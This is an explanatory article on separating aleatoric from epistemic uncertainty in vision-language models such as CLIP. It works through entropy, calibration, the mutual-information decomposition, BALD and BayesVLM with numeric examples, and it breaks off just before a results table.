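# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in vision-language model predictions, and what each says about correctness

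## Two sources of uncertainty in a vision-language model's prediction

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and either scores how well they match or writes a text answer. Its predictions can be wrong, so researchers estimate how uncertain the model is about each one. They commonly divide this uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, as when a photograph is too poor to tell what it shows, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) define the two words as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge", and date the pair's popularity in machine learning to work by Gal, Kendall and others in 2016 and 2017.

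When a model's prediction about a scan is uncertain, separating the two sources of uncertainty could help a doctor decide whether to order a better scan or distrust the model. Whether either kind of uncertainty also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones is a separate, harder question.

### How the two kinds of VLM arrive at an answer

A contrastive classifier labels an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a shared space. For every batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine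 of the angle between two embeddings) of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones.

To classify a photograph, the user writes out the candidate classes, usually in a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The template helps because captions on the internet are seldom a single word; on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, it added 1.3 points of accuracy. CLIP then computes the similarity between the image and each description. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives the remaining arithmetic: multiply each similarity by 100, then apply the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities. With $s_c$ for the similarity to class $c$:

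$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a bird has similarity 0.27 to "robin", 0.26 to "sparrow" and 0.24 to "wren". The probabilities are then 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. They depend only on the differences between the similarities, and a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If all three similarities were 0.1 lower, none of the descriptions would fit well, but the probabilities would be the same. The probabilities also sum to one over the classes the user listed, so "some other bird" gets no probability unless it is on the list.

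A generative VLM writes its answer instead. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. LLaVA, an early and simple version, multiplies the output of CLIP's image encoder by a trained matrix, which turns the image into a sequence of "visual tokens" the same size as word vectors (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). More recent systems keep this design. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token, and a language model with up to 235 billion parameters.

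The language model then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens so far; the system picks one and repeats. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps, which Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, write as

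$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the image and question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. If the answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.72. There is a catch that a contrastive classifier does not have. Asked which city the Eiffel Tower stands in, a model can say "Paris" in a dozen different sentences, each with its own probability, and the probability of one sentence is then a poor guide to how much the model favours Paris.

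Despite this difference, both kinds of VLM produce a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels or answers for one input. The question is what a spread-out distribution means.

### A blurred photograph and an unfamiliar species

Uncertainty is aleatoric when the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. For example, a photograph of a small brown bird may be so blurred that no ornithologist could tell whether it shows a robin or a sparrow. Even a model trained on every bird photograph ever taken would have to divide its probability between the two.

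The model may also divide its probability between robin and sparrow when given a sharp photograph of a species that never appeared in its training data. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a gap in the model's training. The photograph has enough detail for an ornithologist to name the species at a glance.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same contrast without pictures. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and also on whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book would tell them how the coin will land.

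Something similar to the unfamiliar species example happens with real models. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on Flowers102, a dataset of flower photographs labelled by species, and it scored more than 10 points lower than a simple classifier trained on an older network's features. It even did worse than a classifier that used CLIP's own image features and had seen one labelled photograph per species. So CLIP's image encoder already captured much of what distinguishes the flowers, and CLIP mostly lacked the link between a flower's appearance and its name. Radford and colleagues suspect that CLIP's results vary across specialised datasets mainly because the training data held more relevant material for some than for others.

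Most photographs mix the two sources. A slightly blurred picture of a rare bird is hard for both reasons, and the remedies differ. According to a medical imaging tutorial from creatis-myriad, if aleatoric uncertainty is high, the clinician can run another test and the engineer can give the model an additional kind of input; if epistemic uncertainty is high, the clinician should not rely on the prediction, and the case is a good candidate for further training.

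### What counts as reducible

Short definitions in textbooks and papers usually distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty by what can be done about them. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, summarise the traditional view that epistemic uncertainty is reducible and aleatoric uncertainty is not. Another million bird photographs will not sharpen a blurred one, but the model would learn an unfamiliar species from a few labelled photographs of it.

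Whether aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible depends on which information is available. A second, sharper frame or a recording of the song could identify the blurred bird and remove uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that more examples of the same sort don't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. However, a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so the extra feature tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind is absolute, because both depend on the inputs, possible outputs, family of models and source of data that one has decided to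 hold fixed.

Epistemic uncertainty can remain however much of the usual training data a model sees. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit. Every training input is of type 0, and its label is random and unrelated to the bit. The label of a type 1 input equals the bit. After a million training examples, both values of a type 1 label are still equally likely, but one labelled type 1 example would reveal the answer. This uncertainty is not aleatoric, because the bit fully determines the type 1 label.

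The unfamiliar species is such a case, because the model learns nothing about the bird's name from more pictures in a collection that never includes it. Real collections rarely exclude anything completely, and Young's mathematics covers this case too. If a fraction η of the examples is of the useful type, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η, so a species that appears once in a million pictures takes something like a million pictures to make a difference. Young therefore treats reducibility as a property of the uncertainty together with the data one is allowed to collect.

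Users can ask generative VLMs ambiguous questions about clear images. "What is that?" has no single answer when the photograph shows a bird on a fence. The ambiguity remains unless the system can ask a clarifying question, such as "the bird or the fence?" Kirchhof and colleagues cite such cases as a reason to abandon the two-way division in conversational systems. A milder remedy is to make the terms clear enough to use by stating in advance what additional information is allowed. If the image and question are fixed but training data can come from anywhere, uncertainty about the blurred bird is aleatoric and uncertainty about the unfamiliar species is epistemic.

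### Entropy and confidence

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the answer it chooses, or another score used in its place. For the bird with similarities 0.27, 0.26 and 0.24, confidence is 0.705. It does not reflect how the remaining probability is distributed.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution. If an outcome has probability $p$, its "surprise" is $-\ln p$: zero for a certain outcome, and larger the less likely the outcome. Entropy is the average surprise, with the model's own probabilities as the weights:

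$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Two equally likely labels give $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats. A split of 0.9 to 0.1 gives $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303$, or about 0.33, and a certain prediction gives 0. The three-way bird prediction has an entropy of 0.71 nats, compared with a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when all three labels are equally likely.

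Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. A model that gives 0.5 to each of two labels has confidence 0.5 and entropy 0.69. A model that gives 0.5 to one label and 0.1 to each of five others has the same confidence but an entropy of 1.50.

Neither quantity involves the right answer. Bickford Smith and colleagues state this precisely for entropy, and they criticize earlier papers for drawing misleading links between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Entropy is the penalty the forecaster expects if its own probabilities are correct. If they are not, its average penalty can be higher or lower than the entropy. A model that gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong one of two labels has an entropy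 of only 0.06. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two less extreme cases, ImageNet photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabeled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall" with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

### Two tests of an uncertainty score

How well a score relates to correctness is thus something to measure, and there are two different things to measure.

One test of an uncertainty score is whether it ranks wrong answers above right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the score is a confidence, low confidence counts as high uncertainty.

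Selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold, relies on ranking answers by uncertainty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it withholds the 20 answers with the highest uncertainty, and 15 of those are wrong, then 65 of the remaining 80 are right. Accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, but the model also withholds 5 correct answers.

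The other test is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. The gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Real predictions come with many different confidences, so evaluators sort them into groups of similar confidence, find the gap in each, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

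$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions. The usual finding, which creatis-myriad credits to Guo and colleagues in 2017, is that modern neural networks are overconfident, as the model in this example is.

A score can pass one of these tests and fail the other. The three imaginary models here each give 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Answers with the same confidence value form a group.

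| Confidence on the 70 right answers | Confidence on the 30 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.305 | 1.0 |

The model that always reports 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but useless for selective prediction, because its errors get the same confidence as its correct answers. The model that reports 0.95 and 0.90 is badly overconfident about its mistakes, but rejecting every answer below 0.93 would remove all of them. (Its ECE also depends on the grouping, and falls to 0.235 when all 100 answers are in one group because the two gaps partly cancel.) Subtracting 0.2 from every confidence turns the model that always reports 0.90 into the one that always reports 0.70. This fixes the calibration completely but, like any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores, doesn't improve the ranking.

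Which test matters depends on the use. A hospital that sends the most doubtful tenth of its scans to a specialist needs only the ranking, while one that weighs the consequences of an error against the specialist's time needs the actual error rate. Entropy is not a probability of error and can exceed 1, so comparing it with an error rate makes no sense without some conversion, but one can still test how well it ranks predictions.

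### Why one number hides the source

A user cannot tell from any of this which kind of uncertainty is present. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show why with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other has an unknown bias, and every bias from "always heads" to "always tails" is equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 for both. For the second coin, that 1/2 is an average over all possible biases, and the average does not show that the bias is unknown.

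A model may give even odds on robin and sparrow for both the blurred photograph and the unfamiliar species. Confidence is then 0.5 and entropy 0.69 nats in each case. Because the two distributions are identical, no calculation from a single distribution can distinguish the cases. Telling them apart requires several predictions for the same photograph, for instance from several models that all fit the training data. For the blurred bird, each model might give even odds. For the unfamiliar species, half the models might favour robin and half sparrow, so that only their average gives even odds.

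## The mutual-information formula

Distinguishing the blurred bird from the unfamiliar species requires several predictions for the same photograph and a short calculation. The calculation takes N predictive distributions, called members, such as those from N separately trained models, and uses only averages and entropies.

### Splitting the entropy of the average

Write $p_{i,c}$ for the probability that member $i$ gives to label $c$. Averaging over the members, one label at a time, gives the average prediction $\bar p$:

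$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{i,c}$$

Total uncertainty (TU) is the entropy of this average:

$$\text{TU} = H(\bar p)$$

Some of that entropy is already present in the individual members. If one knew which member had the right probabilities, the entropy of that member's distribution would still remain. The formula attributes this remainder to the data and, since nobody knows which member is right, averages it over all of them. The result is the aleatoric uncertainty (AU):

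$$\text{AU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)$$

Whatever is left is the epistemic uncertainty (EU):

$$\text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$$

TU averages the members' predictions and then takes the entropy, while AU takes each member's entropy and then averages the results. When all the members are identical, the order makes no difference and EU is zero.

### Why the difference is a mutual information

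Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one unknown quantity reduces the entropy of another. Here the two quantities are the label and the identity of the member.

Imagine generating a label in two steps. First pick a member $M$ at random, each with probability 1/N. Then draw a label $Y$ from that member's distribution. Someone who does not know $M$ should expect label $c$ with probability $\bar p_c$, so for this person the entropy of $Y$ is TU. Someone who knows $M$ would use $p_M$ instead, and the entropy is then AU on average, written $H(Y \mid M)$. The mutual information between $Y$ and $M$ is the difference:

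$$I(Y; M) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid M) = \text{TU} - \text{AU} = \text{EU}$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so EU is also the amount that the label would reveal about the member. Suppose two of four members give robin a probability of 99% and the other two give it 1%. At first all four members are equally plausible, and the entropy of $M$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats. If the bird is then labeled a robin, Bayes' rule reweights each member by the probability it gave to robin, which leaves two members at 49.5% each and two at 0.5% each. The entropy of $M$ falls by 0.637 nats, to 0.749. A sparrow label would have lowered it by the same amount. If all four members had given robin 50%, the label would have left them equally plausible and the entropy unchanged.

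Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, use this second reading to explain why mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. The true label would provide a lot of information about the model's parameters only if the training data has not already determined them well for inputs of this kind.

### EU as average disagreement

EU can also be written as the average distance of the members from their average prediction, if "distance" means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measures the cost of using the wrong probabilities. Suppose labels occur with probabilities $p$ but a forecaster uses $q$. The forecaster's average surprise is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$. With the right probabilities it would have been $H(p)$. The KL divergence is the excess:

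$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c - H(p) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

For example, if a forecaster uses 50/50 when the true probabilities are 90/10, the average surprise is 0.693. The lowest possible average is 0.325, so the divergence is 0.368. If the forecaster instead uses 90/10 when the true probabilities are 50/50, the divergence is 0.511. Because swapping the two distributions changes the divergence, it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

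Now take the divergence of each member from the average prediction, and average over the members:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, \bar p) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_c p_{i,c} \ln \bar p_c \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

The last term is AU. In the term before it, $\ln \bar p_c$ is the same for every member, so averaging the $p_{i,c}$ first gives $-\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$, which is TU. The right-hand side is therefore TU − AU, or EU. *From Uncertainty to Trust* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generative VLMs, introduces the split in this form.

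The KL form also shows why EU cannot be negative. For any positive number $x$, $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = q_c/p_c$ and summing over the labels with $p_c > 0$ gives

$$-\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c} \;\le\; \sum_c (q_c - p_c) \;\le\; 0$$

The last step holds because the $p_c$ sum to 1 and the $q_c$ sum to at most 1. So every KL divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. EU is an average of such divergences, so it is zero only if every member's distribution equals the average, meaning all members have the same distribution.

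AU cannot be negative either, so EU cannot exceed TU. Smith and Gal point out that when the average prediction is confident, meaning it has low entropy, EU must also be low, whatever the reason for the confidence. EU also has an upper limit that does not depend on the predictions. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, give this limit as the logarithm of the number of labels or the number of members, whichever is smaller.

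### Four members, four cases

Let four members choose between robin and sparrow. The second column of the table gives the probability that each of them assigns to robin.

| Case | Members' probabilities for robin | Average | True label | TU | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | either | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50 | either | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
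| C | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | robin | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| D | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | sparrow | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In Case B, the average prediction is 50/50, so TU is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Each member's prediction has an entropy of $0.99 \times 0.010 + 0.01 \times 4.605$, or 0.056. All four members have the same entropy, so AU is also 0.056. Subtracting AU from TU leaves 0.637. The KL form gives the same number, since each member's divergence from 50/50 is 0.693 − 0.056.

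The average prediction is the same in A and B, but the uncertainty splits differently. As one would hope, all of it is aleatoric in A, the blurred bird, and 92% of it is epistemic in B, the unfamiliar species.

EU depends on how far apart the members' probabilities are, as well as on how many members favour each label. If the probabilities in case B were 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.99 and 0.01, two members would still favour robin and two sparrow, and TU would still be 0.693. But AU would rise to 0.500 and EU would fall to 0.193, because each member would give more probability to the other bird.

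Cases C and D differ only in which bird is in the photograph. All four members give robin 99%, which is right in C and wrong in D. TU, AU and EU are the same in both cases because the formula does not include the true label. Swapping the words "robin" and "sparrow" in every member's output across a whole test set would make every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. TU, AU and EU would still be the same for every photograph, because entropy does not depend on what the labels are called.

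Uncertainty can still help predict errors. If the members' 99% predictions are well calibrated, D turns up once for every 99 Cs, and an answer with a TU of 0.056 is much more likely to be correct than one with a TU of 0.693. But if all the members have learned the same mistake, D may be common even though AU and EU both stay low.

Case B has a similar but smaller problem. Two of the members are badly wrong whichever bird is in the photograph, and a high EU doesn't show which two.

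### The calculation as a procedure

For one image and a fixed list of labels:

1. Obtain a probability for every label from each of the N members.
2. For each label, average the N probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of this average prediction. This is TU.
4. Compute the entropy of each member's own distribution, and average the N results. This is AU.
5. Subtract AU from TU. This is EU.

Step 2 must average the members' probabilities, not the scores that go into the softmax. Averaging the similarities is an easy mistake with a contrastive classifier such as CLIP. Suppose one member gives a photograph equal similarity to "robin" and "sparrow", and another gives "robin" a similarity 0.10 higher than "sparrow". After the usual multiplication by 100 and the softmax, their probabilities for robin are 50% and 99.995%. The correct average is about 75%, which gives a TU of 0.56, an AU of 0.35 and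 an EU of 0.22 (0.5624 − 0.3468 before rounding). Averaging the similarities instead gives a difference of 0.05 and a probability of 99.3%, with an entropy of only 0.04. The calculated "EU" is then −0.31. Apart from tiny rounding errors, a negative EU always means there is a mistake in the calculation.

### A rule for choosing training examples

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used the formula for active learning, before it was used to judge answers. In active learning, a model's developers choose which unlabelled examples are worth paying someone to label. The paper traces the information-theoretic approach back to Lindley in 1956, and cites MacKay's 1992 proposal to pick the example whose label should most reduce the entropy of the model's parameters.

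That rule is hard to apply. A model may have a very large number of parameters, and the entropy of a distribution over all of them is usually impossible to compute. The rule also requires a new distribution over the parameters for every candidate example and every label it might have, so 1,000 photographs with 10 possible labels could mean 10,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. The label would reveal as much about the parameters as the parameters would about the label, and calculating the latter requires only entropies over labels and the current distribution over parameters. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it picks examples like case B, where the average prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions that contradict each other.

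Their experiments show the effect of subtracting AU. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes, selecting examples by TU alone did poorly, because noisy points have high entropy however many labels one collects. Query by committee, an older method that selects the example on which sampled models' votes are most evenly split, also did poorly. Counting votes leaves out each model's confidence, so probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 give the same two-against-two split as case B, although EU is only 0.0002. On many of the real datasets, selecting by TU worked as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Averaged over all the classification datasets, every rival method needed more labelled examples than BALD to reach the same accuracy.

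So the first evidence for the formula concerned which labels a model would learn most from. An example can be very informative in this sense even if the model already answers it correctly. Case D scores zero, even though its label would be valuable to a human observer.

Houlsby and colleagues wrote of "observation uncertainty" and "model uncertainty". Kendall and Gal (2017) brought the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" into computer vision in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene and to estimate each pixel's distance, and measured how both uncertainties changed with the amount of training data. For street scenes, going from a quarter of the training set to all of it reduced measured epistemic uncertainty from 0.00196 to 0.00136, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no trend: 0.106 with a quarter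 of the data, 0.156 with half and 0.111 with all of it.

Kendall and Gal then tested the street-scene network on photographs of indoor rooms. Epistemic uncertainty rose almost ninefold, to 11.8. They concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar kinds of input. Their depth results support this, since aleatoric uncertainty fell from 0.485 to 0.461. The pixel-labelling results fit that conclusion less well, because aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

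Later papers, including Christensen and colleagues', often cite Kendall and Gal for the mutual-information formula, but Kendall and Gal's experiments used different measures. In the pixel-labelling task, they measured aleatoric uncertainty as an entropy and epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the scores before the softmax. The two measures have different units and don't add up to a total. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) applied the BALD formula to neural networks that classify images, computing it from the softmax outputs of several sampled versions of a network.

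*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) gives the equation in its now-standard form, where total uncertainty (TU) is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part (EU), and EU equals the mutual information. The networks in the paper predicted numbers instead of labels. One test used 750 generated data points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. EU was highest in the gaps between the clusters, where data was scarce, but TU did not distinguish these gaps from the noisy regions.

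Depeweg and colleagues also repeated the active-learning comparison with 150 rounds of data collection. They scored the resulting models by the log-likelihood of new data (higher is better). Selecting by EU beat selecting by TU on the clustered data (−1.79 against −1.92) and in a simulated system with complicated random motion (1.18 against 0.57). It made almost no difference in a third task (−2.04 against −2.06), because EU and TU rose and fell together.

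### Members as draws from a posterior

The formula can be applied to any finite set of predictive distributions. As Christensen and colleagues note, TU, AU and EU depend only on the predictions, not on how they were produced. But interpreting AU and EU as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty requires assuming that the predictions come from models drawn from a posterior.

A posterior gives every possible model a probability, based on how plausible the model was beforehand and how well it explains the training data. If $\theta$ stands for a model's parameters, $x$ for the input and $D$ for the training data, the formula in full is

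$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\big)}_{\text{TU}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{AU}} + \underbrace{I(Y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{EU}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is the average over the whole posterior. The N members are a sample that stands in for it.

The posterior can be computed exactly for Hüllermeier and Waegeman's two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias. The fair coin has only one possible model, so TU and AU are both 0.693 and EU is zero. For the other coin, TU is also 0.693, but the average entropy over all possible biases is exactly 0.5, which leaves an EU of 0.193. If 20 tosses of that coin give 10 heads, biases near one half become much more plausible than the rest. TU stays at 0.693, but AU rises to 0.671 and EU falls to 0.022.

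The formula behaves as it should, since evidence reduces EU and the remaining uncertainty is that of a fair coin. The example also shows that AU is an estimate. AU rose by a third, although the coin had not changed, because AU is an average over the models that are still plausible.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a neural network with millions of parameters. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) notes that researchers instead approximate the averages by Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing some models at random and averaging over them. Equal weighting is correct because more plausible models are drawn more often. Christensen and colleagues show that with only a few draws, the estimate of EU is too low on average.

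The split can be badly misleading when the members are not draws from a posterior. Running one model four times without randomness gives four identical distributions, so EU is zero and the formula counts all the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, even for photographs of the unfamiliar species. Conversely, if one of four models is poorly trained, it may disagree with the others about birds that the training data covers well, and the formula will count this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

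Christensen and colleagues use "posterior sample" loosely, for separately trained networks as well as for approximate Bayesian methods. A single downloaded CLIP model comes with one setting of its parameters and no posterior, so its user must find another source of ensemble members.

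## Obtaining several predictions from an image classifier such as CLIP

A released CLIP model always gives the same prediction for the same image and class descriptions. To get predictions that can disagree, one has to vary the weights, the wording of the class descriptions or the image. One can apply the formula in each case, but the meaning of EU depends on what varied.

### Several models, or one model with parts switched off

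The most direct way to obtain several predictions is to use an ensemble, which means training the same network N times from different random starting points and running all N networks on the photograph. If the training data doesn't determine a bird's name, the networks may give different predictions, and EU measures how much they differ. For CLIP, this would require repeating the whole training N times and encoding each image N times, once per network.

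A user could instead download several existing models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, its open reimplementation OpenCLIP and Google's SigLIP. These differ in training data, design and starting point, so EU reflects all of these differences. Fine-tuning N copies of one CLIP on a small labelled dataset also takes little compute, but the copies start from the same encoders and share the gaps in what those encoders learned. EU then mostly measures what the fine-tuning data leaves undetermined.

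Dropout can produce several predictions from a single model. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Developers normally turn it off afterwards, but leaving it on gives a slightly different prediction on every pass. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) lists dropout, posterior sampling and ensembles as interchangeable sources of members for classifiers in general, and applies the TU, AU and EU formula to all three. Dropout requires one pass through the network per member and no extra training. EU then measures how much the prediction depends on which units are switched off, and its value also depends on the dropout rate. Adding dropout to a model trained without it can make the predictions worse, and some of the disagreement between members will then come from that damage.

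### A distribution over CLIP's last layers

*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes BayesVLM, a method that gives an already trained CLIP an approximate posterior over its weights. It uses a Laplace approximation, which is a Gaussian centred on the released weights. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change to the weights makes the training loss much worse, because the training data determines those directions well. It is wide where the loss hardly changes, since many other values would have fitted almost equally well. The second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian) measure how steeply it rises. The prior comes from weight decay, the penalty on large weights used in CLIP's training.

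Each of CLIP's two encoders ends in a matrix that maps its features into the shared embedding space, $P$ for images and $Q$ for text. Only these two matrices get a probability distribution. The earlier layers stay fixed because they have too many parameters for the calculation.

CLIP's training loss for one image-text pair depends on all the other pairs in the batch, whereas a standard Bayesian model assumes independent examples. Baumann and colleagues therefore treat CLIP as two separate classifiers, one that matches images to fixed text embeddings and one that matches texts to fixed image embeddings. This makes the distributions over $P$ and $Q$ independent. As a check, they estimated the size of the second derivatives that link the two matrices. These were about 0.37 times the average size of those within each matrix, where a ratio near 1 would mean strong dependence.

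The steepness estimate uses 327,680 image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web dataset. These pairs are a small part of the training data, so the method compensates with a multiplier called the pseudo-data count. The multiplier was tuned on labelled ImageNet pictures, so the method uses some labels, but it does not retrain the network.

#### From the matrices to an embedding

Write $\phi$ for the features that the image encoder produces before the last matrix. Because a linear map of a Gaussian is again Gaussian, the image embedding $g$ has the distribution

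$$g \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(P\phi,\; \big(\phi^\top \tilde{A}^{-1}\phi\big)\,\tilde{B}^{-1}\Big)$$

The mean $P\phi$ is CLIP's ordinary embedding. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ summarises which features occurred in the sampled training images, and $\tilde{B}$ summarises how sensitive the loss is to changes in the embedding. The scalar $\phi^\top \tilde{A}^{-1}\phi$ makes the uncertainty specific to an image. It is small when the features point in directions that were common in the training data and large when they point in rare ones. Text embeddings $h$ get a distribution in the same way.

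#### From embeddings to class probabilities

With uncertain embeddings, the cosine similarity $S$ is uncertain too. Baumann and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian, using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each coordinate of the two embeddings:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] \approx \frac{\sum_i \mu_{g,i}\,\mu_{h,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}}$$

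$$\text{Var}[S] \approx \frac{\sum_i \big[\sigma_{g,i}^2(\sigma_{h,i}^2+\mu_{h,i}^2)+\sigma_{h,i}^2\,\mu_{g,i}^2\big]}{\sum_i (\mu_{g,i}^2+\sigma_{g,i}^2)\,\sum_i (\mu_{h,i}^2+\sigma_{h,i}^2)}$$

If all the variances are zero, the first line is the ordinary cosine similarity and the second is zero. Larger variances pull the expected similarity towards zero. The class probabilities then follow from a softmax with one extra factor, where $t$ is CLIP's usual multiplier of about 100:

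$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{t\,\mathbb{E}[S_c]}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,t^2\,\text{Var}[S_c]}}\right)$$

For the bird with similarities 0.27, 0.26 and 0.24, plain CLIP gives robin a probability of 70.5%. If each similarity has a standard deviation of 0.01, the square root is 1.18 and robin's probability falls to 66.3%. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it falls to 53.5%. The label can also change when the variances differ between classes. With a standard deviation of 0.012 for robin and 0.010 for sparrow, robin scores 21.6 and sparrow scores 22.0, so the label changes to sparrow.

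The result is one averaged distribution, whose entropy approximates TU. Because it is a single prediction, it can't be used to separate AU from EU. To get those, one has to draw several versions of $P$ and $Q$ from their Gaussians, compute the class probabilities for each, and apply the formula. Baumann and colleagues sample this way to compute the BALD score, which equals EU. This EU measures how far the training data leaves the last matrices undetermined for features like these. It does not reflect errors made earlier in the model. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar species the same features as a common sparrow, the Gaussian will be as narrow as it is for sparrows.

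The term "epistemic" can be applied loosely. In one demonstration, Baumann and colleagues covered more and more of a single clip-art picture with grey squares, and the variance of the similarity rose. They interpret this as model uncertainty under unfamiliar conditions, which is plausible, but the squares also remove information from the picture, and missing information is the usual example of aleatoric uncertainty.

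### How well calibrated BayesVLM is

The main tests evaluate the averaged prediction. The table gives ECE in percent for an OpenCLIP model on seven datasets of objects, scenes and actions. Temperature scaling fits a single softmax temperature on ImageNet and uses it for all images. Test-time augmentation combines predictions for many crops of each image.

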